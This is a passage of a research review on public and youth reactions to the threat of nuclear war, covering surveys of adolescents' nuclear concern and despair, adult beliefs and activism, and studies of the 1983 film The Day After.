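In 1986 Gregory Diamond and Jerald Bachman used the Michigan surveys of 1975 to 1984 to argue that "nuclear anxiety" was a misleading label for two separate things. Students scored high in "nuclear concern" if they often worried about the risk of nuclear war, and high in "nuclear despair" if they thought nuclear or biological annihilation likely and doubted that the human race would survive. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, quotes these definitions and reports that the two scores were uncorrelated.

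Students high in concern tended to be interested in government and other social issues, to think political action could work, and to want to take part in it. According to *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, a summary of the findings, they also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so frequent worry did not simply reflect membership in the peace movement. Students high in despair had lower self-esteem, distrusted political institutions, got into more trouble and showed more signs of poor mental health.

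These are correlations, and the causes could run in several directions. Unhappy teenagers may agree with any gloomy statement about the future, so low spirits may have produced the despair. The question about worry was part of a list of national problems, and students with no interest in such problems would be unlikely to worry about any of them, which could explain part of the link between concern and politics. The despair score is only an approximate measure of fatalism, because neither of its two questions was about whether anything could be done to prevent a war.

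Diamond and Bachman (1986), in *High School Seniors' Styles of Coping with the Nuclear Threat, 1975-1984*, concluded that as the danger seemed to grow, young people had mostly retreated to the view that war was not imminent rather than become fatalistic. This fits with the rising number who expected annihilation in their lifetime, because a lifetime seems long to a seventeen-year-old. It may also explain why so many who expected annihilation still planned to marry. Diamond and Bachman thought that arguments about how soon a war might come could move people more than further descriptions of how terrible it would be.

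Three of the other surveys also found that worry and hopelessness did not go together. In California, the most worried students scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, talked to their parents more and were more hopeful that people could prevent a nuclear war. Goldenring and Doctor found the same in a second sample of 250. In Finland, young people who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no chance of change.

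The Toronto figures are the most detailed. Among 12- and 13-year-olds who had felt no fear of nuclear war in the previous month, 77 percent thought they had no influence over the threat. The share fell to 61 percent among those afraid a few times, 43 percent among those afraid once or twice a week, and 35 percent among those afraid almost every day. Because this pattern appears within a single school grade, it cannot be explained by any general tendency for younger children to be both more frightened and more confident.

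Fuld and Nevin would have expected this result, because in their account people who feel helpless stop noticing the threat. Lifton could also have cited it as support, if the calm children had numbed themselves. A simpler explanation is that some children cared little about public affairs, and so neither worried about war nor imagined influencing it. The survey does not show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the idea that fear by itself makes young people feel helpless.

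The Toronto students who were afraid every day were no more likely than the others to have taken any action to prevent war. Activism therefore cannot have been the source of their confidence that they could influence events, though Shani, Horn and Boehnke note in *Developmental Trajectories of Political Engagement from Adolescence to Mid-Adulthood* that youth activism and political efficacy tend to go together.

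A study from Wisconsin seems to contradict the other three. In *The psychosocial impact and developmental implications of the threat of nuclear war*, Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987) found that among 270 adolescents, those who felt most threatened were also the most pessimistic about the world and their own lives. The results probably differ because the Wisconsin researchers asked for opinions and expectations, such as whether a nuclear war was likely and whether anyone could survive it. A student who thought war was likely and that no one could survive it would be closer to what Diamond and Bachman call despair than to what they call concern. The Wisconsin students were also volunteers from three high schools in one town.

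### Class, campaigning and the wording of questions

The best-known critic of this research was Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist who had spent years interviewing children. Speaking to scientists at Los Alamos in the summer of 1984, he mocked colleagues who briefly interviewed children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war and believed them when they said they were frightened. He wanted to know which children were afraid and asked, "And who doesn't give a damn about the nuclear bomb?" Coles had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. He concluded that the worried ones were largely from well-off families, often with parents active in the anti-nuclear movement. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked to him about drugs, drink and a future without work.

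Long acquaintance with a child can reveal things a questionnaire misses, but Beardslee pointed out that Coles had not explained how he chose the children or decided which ones to write about. The survey data also mostly contradicted him. In Finland, young people of every class thought about the threat of war. In Toronto, the children who felt fear daily came from poorer homes on average, and the New Jersey students answered similarly whatever their economic background. In the 1982 Michigan survey, seniors who did not plan to attend college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46 percent of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34 percent of white seniors.

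Escalona's old figures suggest how Coles could have concluded that poor children were not afraid of the bomb. Among her poorest children, excluding one very pessimistic group from Harlem, 39 percent brought up war without prompting, compared with 62 percent in the lower middle class, 77 percent in the middle of the middle class and 100 percent among upper-middle-class children at private schools. But the poor children who did mention war were at least as pessimistic as the others. Escalona thought that poverty, gangs and worries about work left them less "room" for distant dangers. Coles seems to have been right that the bomb was less salient to poor children, but wrong to infer that they did not fear it.

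Other critics accused the researchers of campaigning through children. *Education Week* (1983) reported that a congressional committee heard from young witnesses in September 1983, including Ursell Austin, a sixteen-year-old from Oakland who said she thought about the bomb almost every day. Mack testified that such worry had grown as the arms race appeared to slip out of control. *The Harvard Crimson* argued that psychiatrists like Mack were using weak research to promote the nuclear freeze, and objected that the notion of denial let them treat anyone who was not frightened as psychologically deficient. It acknowledged that Mack himself urged caution about the findings.

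Some critics went further and said campaigners had created the fear. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* called the freeze movement "the real culprit in traumatizing children". Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* described a school curriculum whose first lesson began with a picture of a mushroom cloud and went on to a child's description of Hiroshima, with advice to teachers to admit their own fears. Such lessons could well have frightened some children, but they can hardly account for the national trend, which began before the freeze drew its crowds. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (Riad, Drobov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of seniors who often worried rose about fourfold between 1975 and 1980. Children themselves usually said they had learned about the threat from television and newspapers. Austin had come across a program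 about Hiroshima one Saturday when nothing else was on, and she said her schools had never discussed the subject.

The complaint about leading questions was justified for the Beardslee and Mack questionnaires, and it would also apply to a New Zealand survey of 876 students whose questions were all about nuclear matters. Daniel Offer's study of 356 high school juniors around Chicago showed how much wording could matter. When his team asked a general question about problems facing the world, only about a fifth of the students mentioned anything nuclear, even counting nuclear power. The following table compares his result with those of surveys that used other kinds of questions.

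| Survey | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Problems facing the world | About 20% named nuclear war or energy |
| Toronto | Three things you worry about most | 51% named war or peace |
| California | How much you worry about each of 20 things | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |
| New York, 1962–63 | The world in ten years, and three wishes | 70% mentioned war or peace |
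| Finland | Your three main fears | 81% named war |

No single percentage therefore describes how many young people worried about nuclear war. Leading questions do not explain the high figures, since the Finnish researchers suggested no answers and got the highest figure of all. However, their respondents could name three fears and may sometimes have meant war of any kind. Offer's students were also older than most of the other respondents. In Toronto, worries about jobs were replacing worries about war at that age.

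### Did the threat do psychological harm?

Escalona believed that the threat of nuclear war harmed children's development, and she called its effect "corrosive and malignant". She argued that teenagers grow up partly because adult life attracts them, and that it loses this attraction if they may never reach it. Her questionnaires recorded only what children expected, so they could not test the claim.

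Beardslee found individual reports of distress, but by 1986 no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychiatric illness, and no large study had tried to find out. In Offer's study, students who brought up nuclear issues did not differ from their classmates in coping ability, drug abuse or delinquency. There were signs of distress short of illness. In Toronto, 16 percent of students said they had sought advice or counseling at school about their nuclear worries, a figure that surprised Beardslee.

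Researchers have to follow teenagers over time to find out whether the frightened ones fare worse later. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) did this in Finland for *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*. In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, they asked students at ten high schools how often they had feared nuclear war during the past month. Slightly under half agreed to a follow-up. In 1995 the researchers sent these students a standard questionnaire that screens for anxiety, depression and similar problems. They left out anyone who had used mental health services by 1991 and analyzed the remaining 626.

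Of those who had not feared nuclear war at all, 24 percent now scored high enough to suggest a common mental disorder, compared with 32 percent of those who had feared it less than once a week and 42 percent of those who had feared it at least weekly. After adjustment for general anxiety and immature ways of coping with stress, the odds of such a score were still about twice as high in the weekly group as in the unafraid group. The difference between the less-than-weekly group and the unafraid group could have been due to chance.

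This Finnish study is the strongest evidence that frequent nuclear fear is a bad sign, but it does not show that the fear caused the harm. Poikolainen and colleagues say that the fear and the harm may both come from an underlying vulnerability. They measured general anxiety and depressive mood at the start, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. They did not give the screening questionnaire in 1990, so they could not tell who would already have scored high on it. The Finnish result seems to conflict with the Californian one, in which the worried were better adjusted. However, the Finnish question was about fear, and a student can worry about a political problem without feeling afraid every week.

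Research on the subject then almost stopped. Abanoub Riad, who studied students in the Czech Republic after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* that his team found hardly any work from the previous decade. They adapted questions from the Cold War and recruited 591 students through social media and student unions in March and April 2022. About 46 percent agreed that the chances of a nuclear war in their lifetime were very high, and 42 percent said they often felt depressed at the possibility. Those who felt depressed about it also scored higher on tests of general anxiety and depression. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022) found a similar link among adults that March in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*. The Czech sample was not random, and students who were already worried may have been more likely to respond.

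Riad and colleagues also asked what the students had done in the previous four weeks. About 24 percent had looked for advice on protecting themselves in a nuclear accident, 19 percent had looked for the nearest bomb shelter, and 9 percent had stockpiled food, fuel or other essentials. Two-thirds agreed that eliminating the possibility of nuclear war, at any price, should be everyone's highest priority. The list of actions covered only private precautions, so the results do not show how many students had acted on that belief.

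## Surveys of adults: who worried, who acted and who did neither

Adults generally reported less worry about nuclear war than children did. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of what adults believed and felt about nuclear war and what they did about it. Most were surveys of Americans, some from as early as 1945. Several were conference papers or unpublished manuscripts, and some covered only college students. Her account is therefore more reliable on beliefs, for which she had national polls, than on emotions.

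### The typical adult

The typical American, in Fiske's description, thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely in the next ten years but quite possible in the longer run. People in a Pittsburgh telephone survey put the chance of one in their lifetimes at a third on average, and people in a Chicago sample put it at a half. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of survival as poor. Fiske calculated from such answers that people were in effect reporting a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

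Sandman estimated that half the country or more expected to die in a nuclear war. The two estimates probably differ because he counted the people who called war likely, while she averaged the odds that people gave. Her average also doesn't show how much people disagreed. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, about a quarter of Americans called nuclear war very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely.

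People's descriptions of the war itself contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete. One person told the Pittsburgh interviewers, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." People said more about ruined buildings and barren land than about the dead and injured, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human misery.

When interviewers asked about their feelings, people mentioned fear, terror, worry and sadness, but most said they didn't think about nuclear war often. Some 77 percent favored a mutual freeze, with few differences by sex, age, income or education, though most did not want the United States to freeze its weapons alone. Most took no action, such as writing to their representatives, signing petitions, or joining or giving money to campaign groups.

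Fiske thought that adults' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in forty years, except that far fewer people now expected to survive. People did picture nuclear war in much the same way in 1954 and 1982, but their expectations of war were less stable, rising and falling with international tension in the polls collected in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*.

### Did the inaction need a special explanation?

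Many writers at the time found this combination of beliefs and behavior bizarre. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) described a failure of response in which "both self-interest and fellow-feeling seem to have died". Sandman and Valenti called the inaction "objectively irrational" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Fiske opened her review by comparing the average American, living with the threat of nuclear war, to a friend who has cancer and a one in three chance of dying from it. The friend believes she can't change her odds, seldom thinks about them and carries on with her life. Some people call her brave and others say she is in denial.

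Fiske mainly argued that most people pay little attention to politics and rarely do more than vote, whatever the issue. Even the enormous disarmament march in New York in June 1982 drew only about a third of one percent of the American population. Few people had reason to think their own efforts would matter, and Fiske found no evidence that they did think so. She also warned psychologists about the "false consensus bias", the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's attitudes. A researcher who feels great urgency about nuclear war may assume that everyone else does too, and then look for whatever is suppressing the feeling.

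Some people also fail to act for reasons that have little to do with their feelings about the bomb. In their work on the Dutch peace movement, Klandermans and Oegema distinguished four reasons for staying away from a mass demonstration. People may not sympathize with the movement, may not have been reached by recruiters, may lack the motivation to go, or may want to go but face an obstacle. If nobody had invited a freeze supporter to a meeting, that alone could explain her absence, without any defense mechanism.

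Fiske's argument explains the lack of action better than the lack of worry. People with no interest in politics can still fear dying, and she conceded that a diagnosis with comparable odds would considerably upset most patients. Therapists who interviewed people at length found deep-seated nuclear fear in some of them, but these people were often prominent activists or patients who had sought out a therapist known as a peace activist. Fiske wanted in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which might have shown whether ordinary people had similar fears. As far as she knew, nobody had done them.

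The cancer comparison also assumes that citizens could not help to prevent a nuclear war. The friend is sensible to get on with her life if she can do nothing about her illness. Fiske acknowledged that no one knew whether citizens were powerless too, and informed people disagreed about it.

### Saving and the fear of war

People who took no political action might still have changed how they lived. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod looked for such a change in how much they saved. He reasoned that someone who expects a catastrophe has less reason to save, because she may not live to spend the money.

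A rough calculation shows how much the expectation of nuclear war should reduce saving. Suppose a woman with forty years to live puts the chance of nuclear war in that time at one in three and thinks the risk is the same every year, or about 1 percent. If she saves money for ten years, there is a 90 percent chance that she will get to spend it before any war. If she saves for a newborn's college education, eighteen years away, the chance is 83 percent. For her, the threat is roughly equivalent to cutting the interest rate by one percentage point. She could take the danger seriously and still save for college, though perhaps a little less. At these odds, it was not strange that people who expected to die in a nuclear war kept saving for their children's education, though this had puzzled Sandman.

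Slemrod added a measure of the perceived threat of nuclear war to a standard statistical model of saving in the postwar United States. One version of the measure used the setting of the Doomsday Clock. Americans seemed to save less when the perceived threat was greater, but this is weak evidence. The Clock reflects the judgment of the *Bulletin*, and public concern often did not follow it. The setting changes only every few years, which leaves few changes to compare with the saving rate. Inflation, taxes and pensions were also changing over the same period, and a national saving rate cannot show whether the people who saved less were the frightened ones.

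Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett addressed that last problem with telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, they found that people who reported more fear of nuclear war were more likely to be drawing down their savings than adding to them. Fear was also associated with changes in how much people saved and with lower planned saving. The relationship remained after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

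This is better evidence, but people's fear and their saving could still have had a common cause. Someone who feels that life is precarious may worry about war and also see little point in planning ahead. The surveys also came after the worst tension of the 1980s had passed. Lifton's theory of numbing was meant to explain the majority who reported hardly any worry, and the result is little help in understanding them, because the people who saved less were those who admitted to being afraid.

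### Activists and survivalists

In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared members of the public with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who build shelters, store food and water, and plan their families' evacuation. The table combines their main findings, as Fiske and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* report them, with Fiske's description of the typical adult.

| | General public | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
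|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is nuclear war? | About even odds in a lifetime | More likely than the public thinks | Relatively likely |
| How much do they worry? | Seldom | More than the public | Little |
| Can citizens help prevent it? | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Can they survive it? | Mostly no | No | Yes |

Activists and survivalists both thought war was a serious possibility. Activists believed that people could prevent a war but not survive one, so they campaigned. Survivalists believed the opposite, so they prepared. Most members of the public doubted that they could prevent or survive a war, and they neither campaigned nor prepared.

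The groups also had different ideas about responsibility. Activists blamed governments for the danger but thought citizens had a moral duty to remove it. Tyler and McGraw compared this attitude to a line of Jesse Jackson's: "You are not responsible for being down, but you are responsible for getting up." Survivalists attributed the danger to historical forces, which lobbying cannot change.

Survivalists were fatalistic about nuclear war but not about their own survival, which they worked hard to secure. Their fatalism probably did steer them away from politics. Surprisingly, survivalists had a weak sense of control over their lives in general, despite their preparations, while activists had a strong one. Fiske suggested that this weak sense of control fitted survivalists' belief in historical forces. She also cautioned that researchers knew much less about survivalists than about activists,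 and one other survey did not find that survivalists considered war especially likely.

A smaller study supports Tyler and McGraw's findings about activists. Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, compared 34 activists from East Lansing peace groups with 59 other people. Both groups rated the chance of nuclear war within five years, within twenty years and in their lifetimes, from 0 (almost impossible) to 6 (almost inevitable), with 3 meaning even odds. The activists averaged about 4.0 and the others about 2.5. Although the activists thought war more likely than not, they scored higher than the others on political efficacy and felt more responsible for doing something.

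In Darland's study, activists reported stronger emotions about nuclear war than other participants did, but about the same amount of depression and helplessness. Some studies in Fiske's review found less hopelessness among activists, so the evidence about their mood is mixed. The evidence is more consistent about their belief that they could influence events.

The sample was not random. Darland knew some of the activists personally, and 39 of the other group were students in a course on social movements, who were probably more interested in the subject than most people. That should have made the two groups look more alike than they were. A bigger problem is the efficacy scale, which Darland assembled afterwards from questions whose answers were correlated. People scored higher if they felt they understood world affairs, or if they disagreed that nuclear war was "probably inevitable". Someone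 could therefore score high because she was well informed or not a fatalist, and not only because she thought she had some influence.

### Five stances toward the bomb

Tyler and McGraw grouped people by what they did, while S. B. Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University grouped them by their outlook on the threat. Fiske summarized five stances from the Colorado work, which she considered preliminary.

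"Romanticists" trusted that basic human goodness would prevent a nuclear war, and thought and worried about it very little. "Hedonists" thought war was highly probable and concluded that they should enjoy themselves now. They said the threat affected them a great deal but were only moderately anxious about it. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war was quite possible and could not be prevented, so they meant to work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety and little effect on their own lives. "Deterrentists" saw a moderate chance of war and worried about it somewhat. "Disarmists" thought about it most and were the most worried and anxious.

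Only one of the five stances is called fatalist, but two others resemble fatalism. A romanticist trusts human goodness to keep the peace and, like a fatalist, is sure that the outcome doesn't depend on her. A hedonist acts as though nothing can be done, even if she has never considered whether that is true. An organizer trying to recruit all three would have to convince the romanticist that the danger is real and the altruistic fatalist, who already knows this, that people can reduce it.

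Hamilton's altruistic fatalists had no hope of preventing a war, but they were calm and wanted to be useful. In the surveys of high school seniors, by contrast, despair went with low self-esteem and poor mental health. Believing that a catastrophe is unavoidable need not make people miserable or selfish, though it may lead them to do good in ways other than working for disarmament.

### What predicted the intention to act

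Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan tested whether protection motivation theory, which Maddux and Rogers had developed with student smokers, could predict people's intentions to take antinuclear action. According to Fiske, they found that people who thought nuclear war both very destructive and very likely were more inclined to get involved. So were people who felt personally capable of political action and believed that such action works. All four judgments in the theory therefore seemed to matter for this political danger. But Wolf and colleagues measured intentions, and people may not have acted on them.

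Some evidence suggests that avoidance also mattered. In *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, a statistical model linked people's intentions directly to both denial and their sense of power over political events. If that is right, Lifton may have identified part of the reason people did not act, and Fuld and Nevin another part.

Activists' more concrete images of nuclear war may also have contributed to their activism. Activists reported thinking about nuclear war for several minutes a day, and they described people screaming, dismembered bodies and miles of rubble. Fiske suggests that frequent thought creates such images and that the images motivate people to act, but one of the studies she cites found that abstract images might also be associated with activism.

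Friends and family may have been just as important. Activists in several studies said that people who mattered to them supported their activism. They may have overestimated this support, because people tend to think their friends agree with them more than they do. In one study, college students' views on nuclear war resembled what they thought their parents believed, but not what their parents actually believed. Activists also make friends in the movement, so they may have gained their supportive friends after joining.

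A later study, *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue, 2000), contradicts much of this. The researchers asked people about their antinuclear attitudes, how much support they would have from others for taking action, and how effective they felt. They then asked what people intended to do and, unlike Wolf and colleagues, gave them several chances to act on the spot. Of the three factors, only attitude significantly predicted what people intended and did.

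The result may partly reflect how the researchers measured attitudes. Attitudes toward particular antinuclear actions predicted behavior better than general attitudes toward nuclear weapons did. Someone's attitude toward signing a petition probably includes their opinion of whether petitions work. If so, the attitude measure already included some of the effect of efficacy, which left little for the separate efficacy score to explain. The timing could also matter, since the study appeared nearly a decade after the Cold War, when there was no mass movement to join. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the link between efficacy and antinuclear action as settled.

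### Did efficacy lead to activism, or activism to efficacy?

The surveys of activists covered people who had already joined the movement, so their confidence might have led them to join, or it might have come from marching with thousands of others and hearing that the government was worried. Activists also have a motive to believe that their work is worthwhile. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for people who did nothing. Sandman and Valenti pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people who feel powerless try not to think about nuclear war, but that feeling powerless is also convenient for those who would rather not think about it.

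A third possibility is that some people are more political than others. Antinuclear activists tended to take part in other kinds of politics too, and those in Darland's study voted, campaigned and followed public affairs more than her comparison group did. Such people may have been confident and active for years before they took up the nuclear issue.

More recent research on political participation in general has the same difficulty. *How Political Efficacy Relates to Online and Offline Political Participation* (Oser et al., 2022) combined 48 studies of 51,860 people in 28 countries and found that those with more political efficacy participated more. But all of the studies measured efficacy and participation at the same time, so adding more of them makes it more certain that the two go together without showing which comes first.

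A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can better show whether efficacy leads to action or action leads to efficacy. Suppose two women are equally active in 1972, but one feels effective and the other feels powerless. If efficacy leads to action, the one who feels effective should be more active by 1974. Now suppose two women feel equally effective in 1972, but only one is active. If action leads to efficacy, the active one should feel more effective by 1974.

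The political scientist Steven Finkel (1985) analyzed interviews that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center conducted with the same Americans in 1972, 1974 and 1976. His statistical model allowed efficacy and participation to influence each other. He found that voting and campaigning raised people's sense of efficacy, even after he accounted for their education. Participation mainly raised "external" efficacy, the belief that the political system responds to people like oneself, and had much less effect on "internal" efficacy, the belief that one can take part in politics effectively.

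So efficacy and participation are linked at least partly because taking part strengthens people's sense of efficacy. It is less certain how far this applies to the antinuclear movement. Voters and campaign workers take part in contests that are decided within months, whereas disarmament activists might protest for years against a government that refused to change its policy. That experience could just as easily convince them that the political system does not respond.

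Activism also can't explain all the efficacy that researchers found, since the frightened but confident students in Toronto had taken no more action than their classmates. If Finkel's result applies to protest, signing a petition or going to a rally may strengthen a newcomer's belief that governments can be influenced, but she will probably need something else, such as practice or training, to become more confident in her own political abilities.

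## The Day After: studies before and after a national broadcast

Activists pictured nuclear war more concretely than other people did, but surveys could not show whether these images had moved them to act. On Sunday, November 20, 1983, ABC showed such images to a large part of the American population in *The Day After*, a television drama, about two hours long, that depicted a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. ABC had announced the date in advance, so researchers could question people before the film and again afterwards.

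### The film and the fight over it

Brandon Stoddard, the president of ABC Motion Pictures, had the idea for *The Day After* after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. According to his daughter's article in The Bulwark, *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023), he believed that "fear had really paralyzed people". He wanted them to talk about nuclear war and decide what to do about it. Television had already taken up the subject in February 1955, when an episode of NBC's *Medic* showed doctors coping with an atomic attack (CONELRAD, 2010). ABC spent $7 million on its film.

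Stoddard insisted that the film took no political side. It never makes clear who fired first. The characters include a surgeon, a farm family preparing for a wedding, and an airman from a missile silo, and none of them voices a political opinion. Radiation sickness slowly kills many of those who survive the missile strikes. Farmers scoff when officials tell them to scrape the poisoned topsoil off their fields and replant. In the last shot, the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his house.

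The film historian Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, doubts that the film was neutral. The screenwriter, Edward Hume, listed books by Helen Caldicott and Jonathan Schell among his main sources. The filmmakers turned down the Pentagon's help because officials there wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, though they also cut a reference to the American missiles bound for Europe. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told reporters that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Officials in Reagan's administration had been saying that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors.

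Both sides in the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Freeze campaigners got advance copies, organized viewing parties and handed out discussion guides, and one boasted that ABC was doing their advertising. The publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave people hopeless and did not address how to prevent a war. Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared its members' schedules for the day after the broadcast so they could treat distraught viewers.

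The controversy helped the ratings. According to Overpeck, the film drew 46 percent of households with a television (a rating of 46) and 62 percent of the sets in use (a share of 62). Neither figure counts people, which is probably why estimates of the audience range from "over 80 million" to about 100 million. About 39 million of the roughly 84 million US households with a television were watching. An average of slightly more than two viewers per household gives an audience of 80 million, and an average of 2.6 gives 100 million. The total also depends on whether one counts people who saw only part of the film.

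ABC followed the film with a live discussion. George Shultz, the secretary of state, spoke first and presented the film as an argument for the administration's policy. He said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the United States kept its weapons so that nobody would use them. The host, Ted Koppel, then turned to a panel that included Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the writer Elie Wiesel. Kissinger called the film simple-minded. Members of the studio audience asked calm, well-informed questions, and several had taken notes.

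### How researchers studied it

Researchers could not randomly assign people to watch a national broadcast, so most relied on quasi-experiments. The timing of their first questions before the film affected what they could detect.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports surveys of households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. The first survey preceded the heaviest publicity, so the differences between the two reflect the publicity as well as the film. They may also reflect other news, such as the Soviet Union's walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also ran a panel study.

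Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after The Day After*, telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some people before the film and others after it. That left almost no time for other events to affect the answers. But the people they called before the film had already lived through weeks of argument about it, so this design could miss any effect of the publicity. It also could measure only first reactions.

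### Attention, images and mood

The clearest effect was on how much people thought about nuclear war. Fiske, who drew on dozens of these studies for her review of adult opinion, reports that people spent more time thinking about it after the film and were far less likely to say they put it out of mind. The effect faded after several weeks. It came as much from the coverage as from the film, because people who had not watched also reported thinking about nuclear war more. Feldman and Sigelman found that people thought about nuclear war more if they had read about the film or discussed it with others.

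The film also changed how people imagined the aftermath. Feldman and Sigelman, and a separate team led by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, found people considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food, social order and the chance of rebuilding the country. The film had dramatized most of these. In Oskamp's study, young people and those with little political experience were especially likely to say they had learned a lot.

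The film's effect on mood was sharp but probably brief. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, gave 37 viewers standard questionnaires immediately before and after they watched it. The average score on the main anxiety scale, which runs from 20 to 80, rose from 41 to 55. Nineteen of them filled in the questionnaires again three days later.

| Average score of the 19 viewers | Before | Just after | Three days later |
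|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (main scale) | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Depression | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

The other 18 viewers dropped out for unknown reasons, and they may have been the ones who stayed upset. The sample was also far from typical, since half the viewers had answered a notice to watch the film at a Unitarian church, and 13 of the 37 were already active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war. The activists' moods did not worsen significantly more than the others'.

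Daniel and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of other upsetting films. The men's anxiety rose by 11 points, compared with 14 points for male students who watched a film about woodworking shop accidents in an earlier study. They suggest that viewers may have defended themselves against such a huge catastrophe, as Lifton would expect, or that a woodworking accident seemed more likely to happen to them. But *The Day After* depressed its viewers more than a film about a slaughterhouse had depressed students.

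According to Fiske, Oskamp's team found a somewhat longer emotional impact, still detectable after at least a couple of weeks, though not every study found changes in every emotion. Few viewers seem to have been overwhelmed. Overpeck reports that the telephone lines for distraught viewers received few calls, and that news coverage still led with viewers who were upset. Some children, the group experts had worried about most, asked when the film was supposed to get scary.

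### Policy, efficacy and action

Fiske cites a dozen studies that looked for changes in opinion about nuclear policy. They used national, local and classroom samples and questioned people anywhere from minutes to months after the film. None found a change, and support for the freeze, arms control and defense spending stayed about the same.

Crossen and colleagues found that support for President Reagan rose, which hardly anyone had expected. They call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the boost that leaders often get in a crisis. Shultz's appearance straight after the film may have contributed, since anyone who kept watching heard him present the government as working to prevent what they had just seen.

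The film did not prompt widespread political action either. Overpeck notes that the White House needed a day to tally its calls and that ABC received about 1,000, but 1,000 is very few for an audience of at least 80 million. Fiske concludes that the White House, Congress and the networks did not receive a flood of mail or calls. People did call a toll-free antinuclear number and contact Physicians for Social Responsibility and similar groups, but most wanted information and were not asking to join a campaign.

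The studies differ on whether the film reduced people's belief in their own political efficacy. Fiske's review lists this belief among the things the film left essentially unchanged, but Schofield and Pavelchak reported three years later that it had fallen. Their respondents also felt more passive about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving it lower and had less desire to survive it. Yet more of them than before, especially those who had watched, said they intended to do something against nuclear war.

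Most theories of fear and efficacy would not predict that combination. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had expected viewers to become less inclined to act, because the film would frighten them without giving them a clear way to remove the threat. Witte's later theory implies much the same. Fiske's account of salience offers one explanation for the opposite result. She argues that people are more likely to act on attitudes they already hold when the issue is on their minds, so viewers who had long favored a freeze may have felt they ought to do something about it. It is also easy to tell an interviewer that one intends to act. The calls for information suggest that some people took a first step, but there is little sign that many went further.

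### Why a shocking film changed so little

The simplest explanation for why support for the freeze held steady is that most Americans already favored it. Some polls found as many as eight in ten in favor in 1982, well before the debate over the film, so there were few people left to convert. But this does not explain why opinion on defense spending also held steady, since the public was much more divided on that issue. Fiske's broader explanation is that political preferences come from people's values, social groups and major historical events, and that a television program seldom changes them.

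*The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue. The Levys, who supported deterrence, saw the film as propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it would shake people out of their complacency. The couples agreed about the film's message, and it confirmed what each already believed. If viewers across the country reacted the same way, the film could have stirred strong feelings on both sides without changing the overall percentages.

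The survey questions may also have missed changes in how much the issue mattered to people. A person who favored a freeze before and after the film would give the same answer both times, even if the issue had moved from the bottom of her list of concerns to the top. Schofield and Pavelchak thought the published polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact because they concentrated on government policy.

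Polls are also bad at detecting small groups of new activists. If one viewer in a hundred had joined the movement, it would have gained at least 800,000 people, but comparing two polls of a thousand people each cannot reliably reveal a shift smaller than about four percentage points. Evidence of recruits would have to come from the movement's own records. Physicians for Social Responsibility said more people seemed to want to join the search for solutions, but according to Overpeck it cited no supporting research.

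Comparisons between viewers and nonviewers are less reliable, because people chose whether to watch and the coverage reached both groups. Even so, a large change in policy opinion would be hard to miss, because it would have appeared in the before-and-after figures for whole samples.

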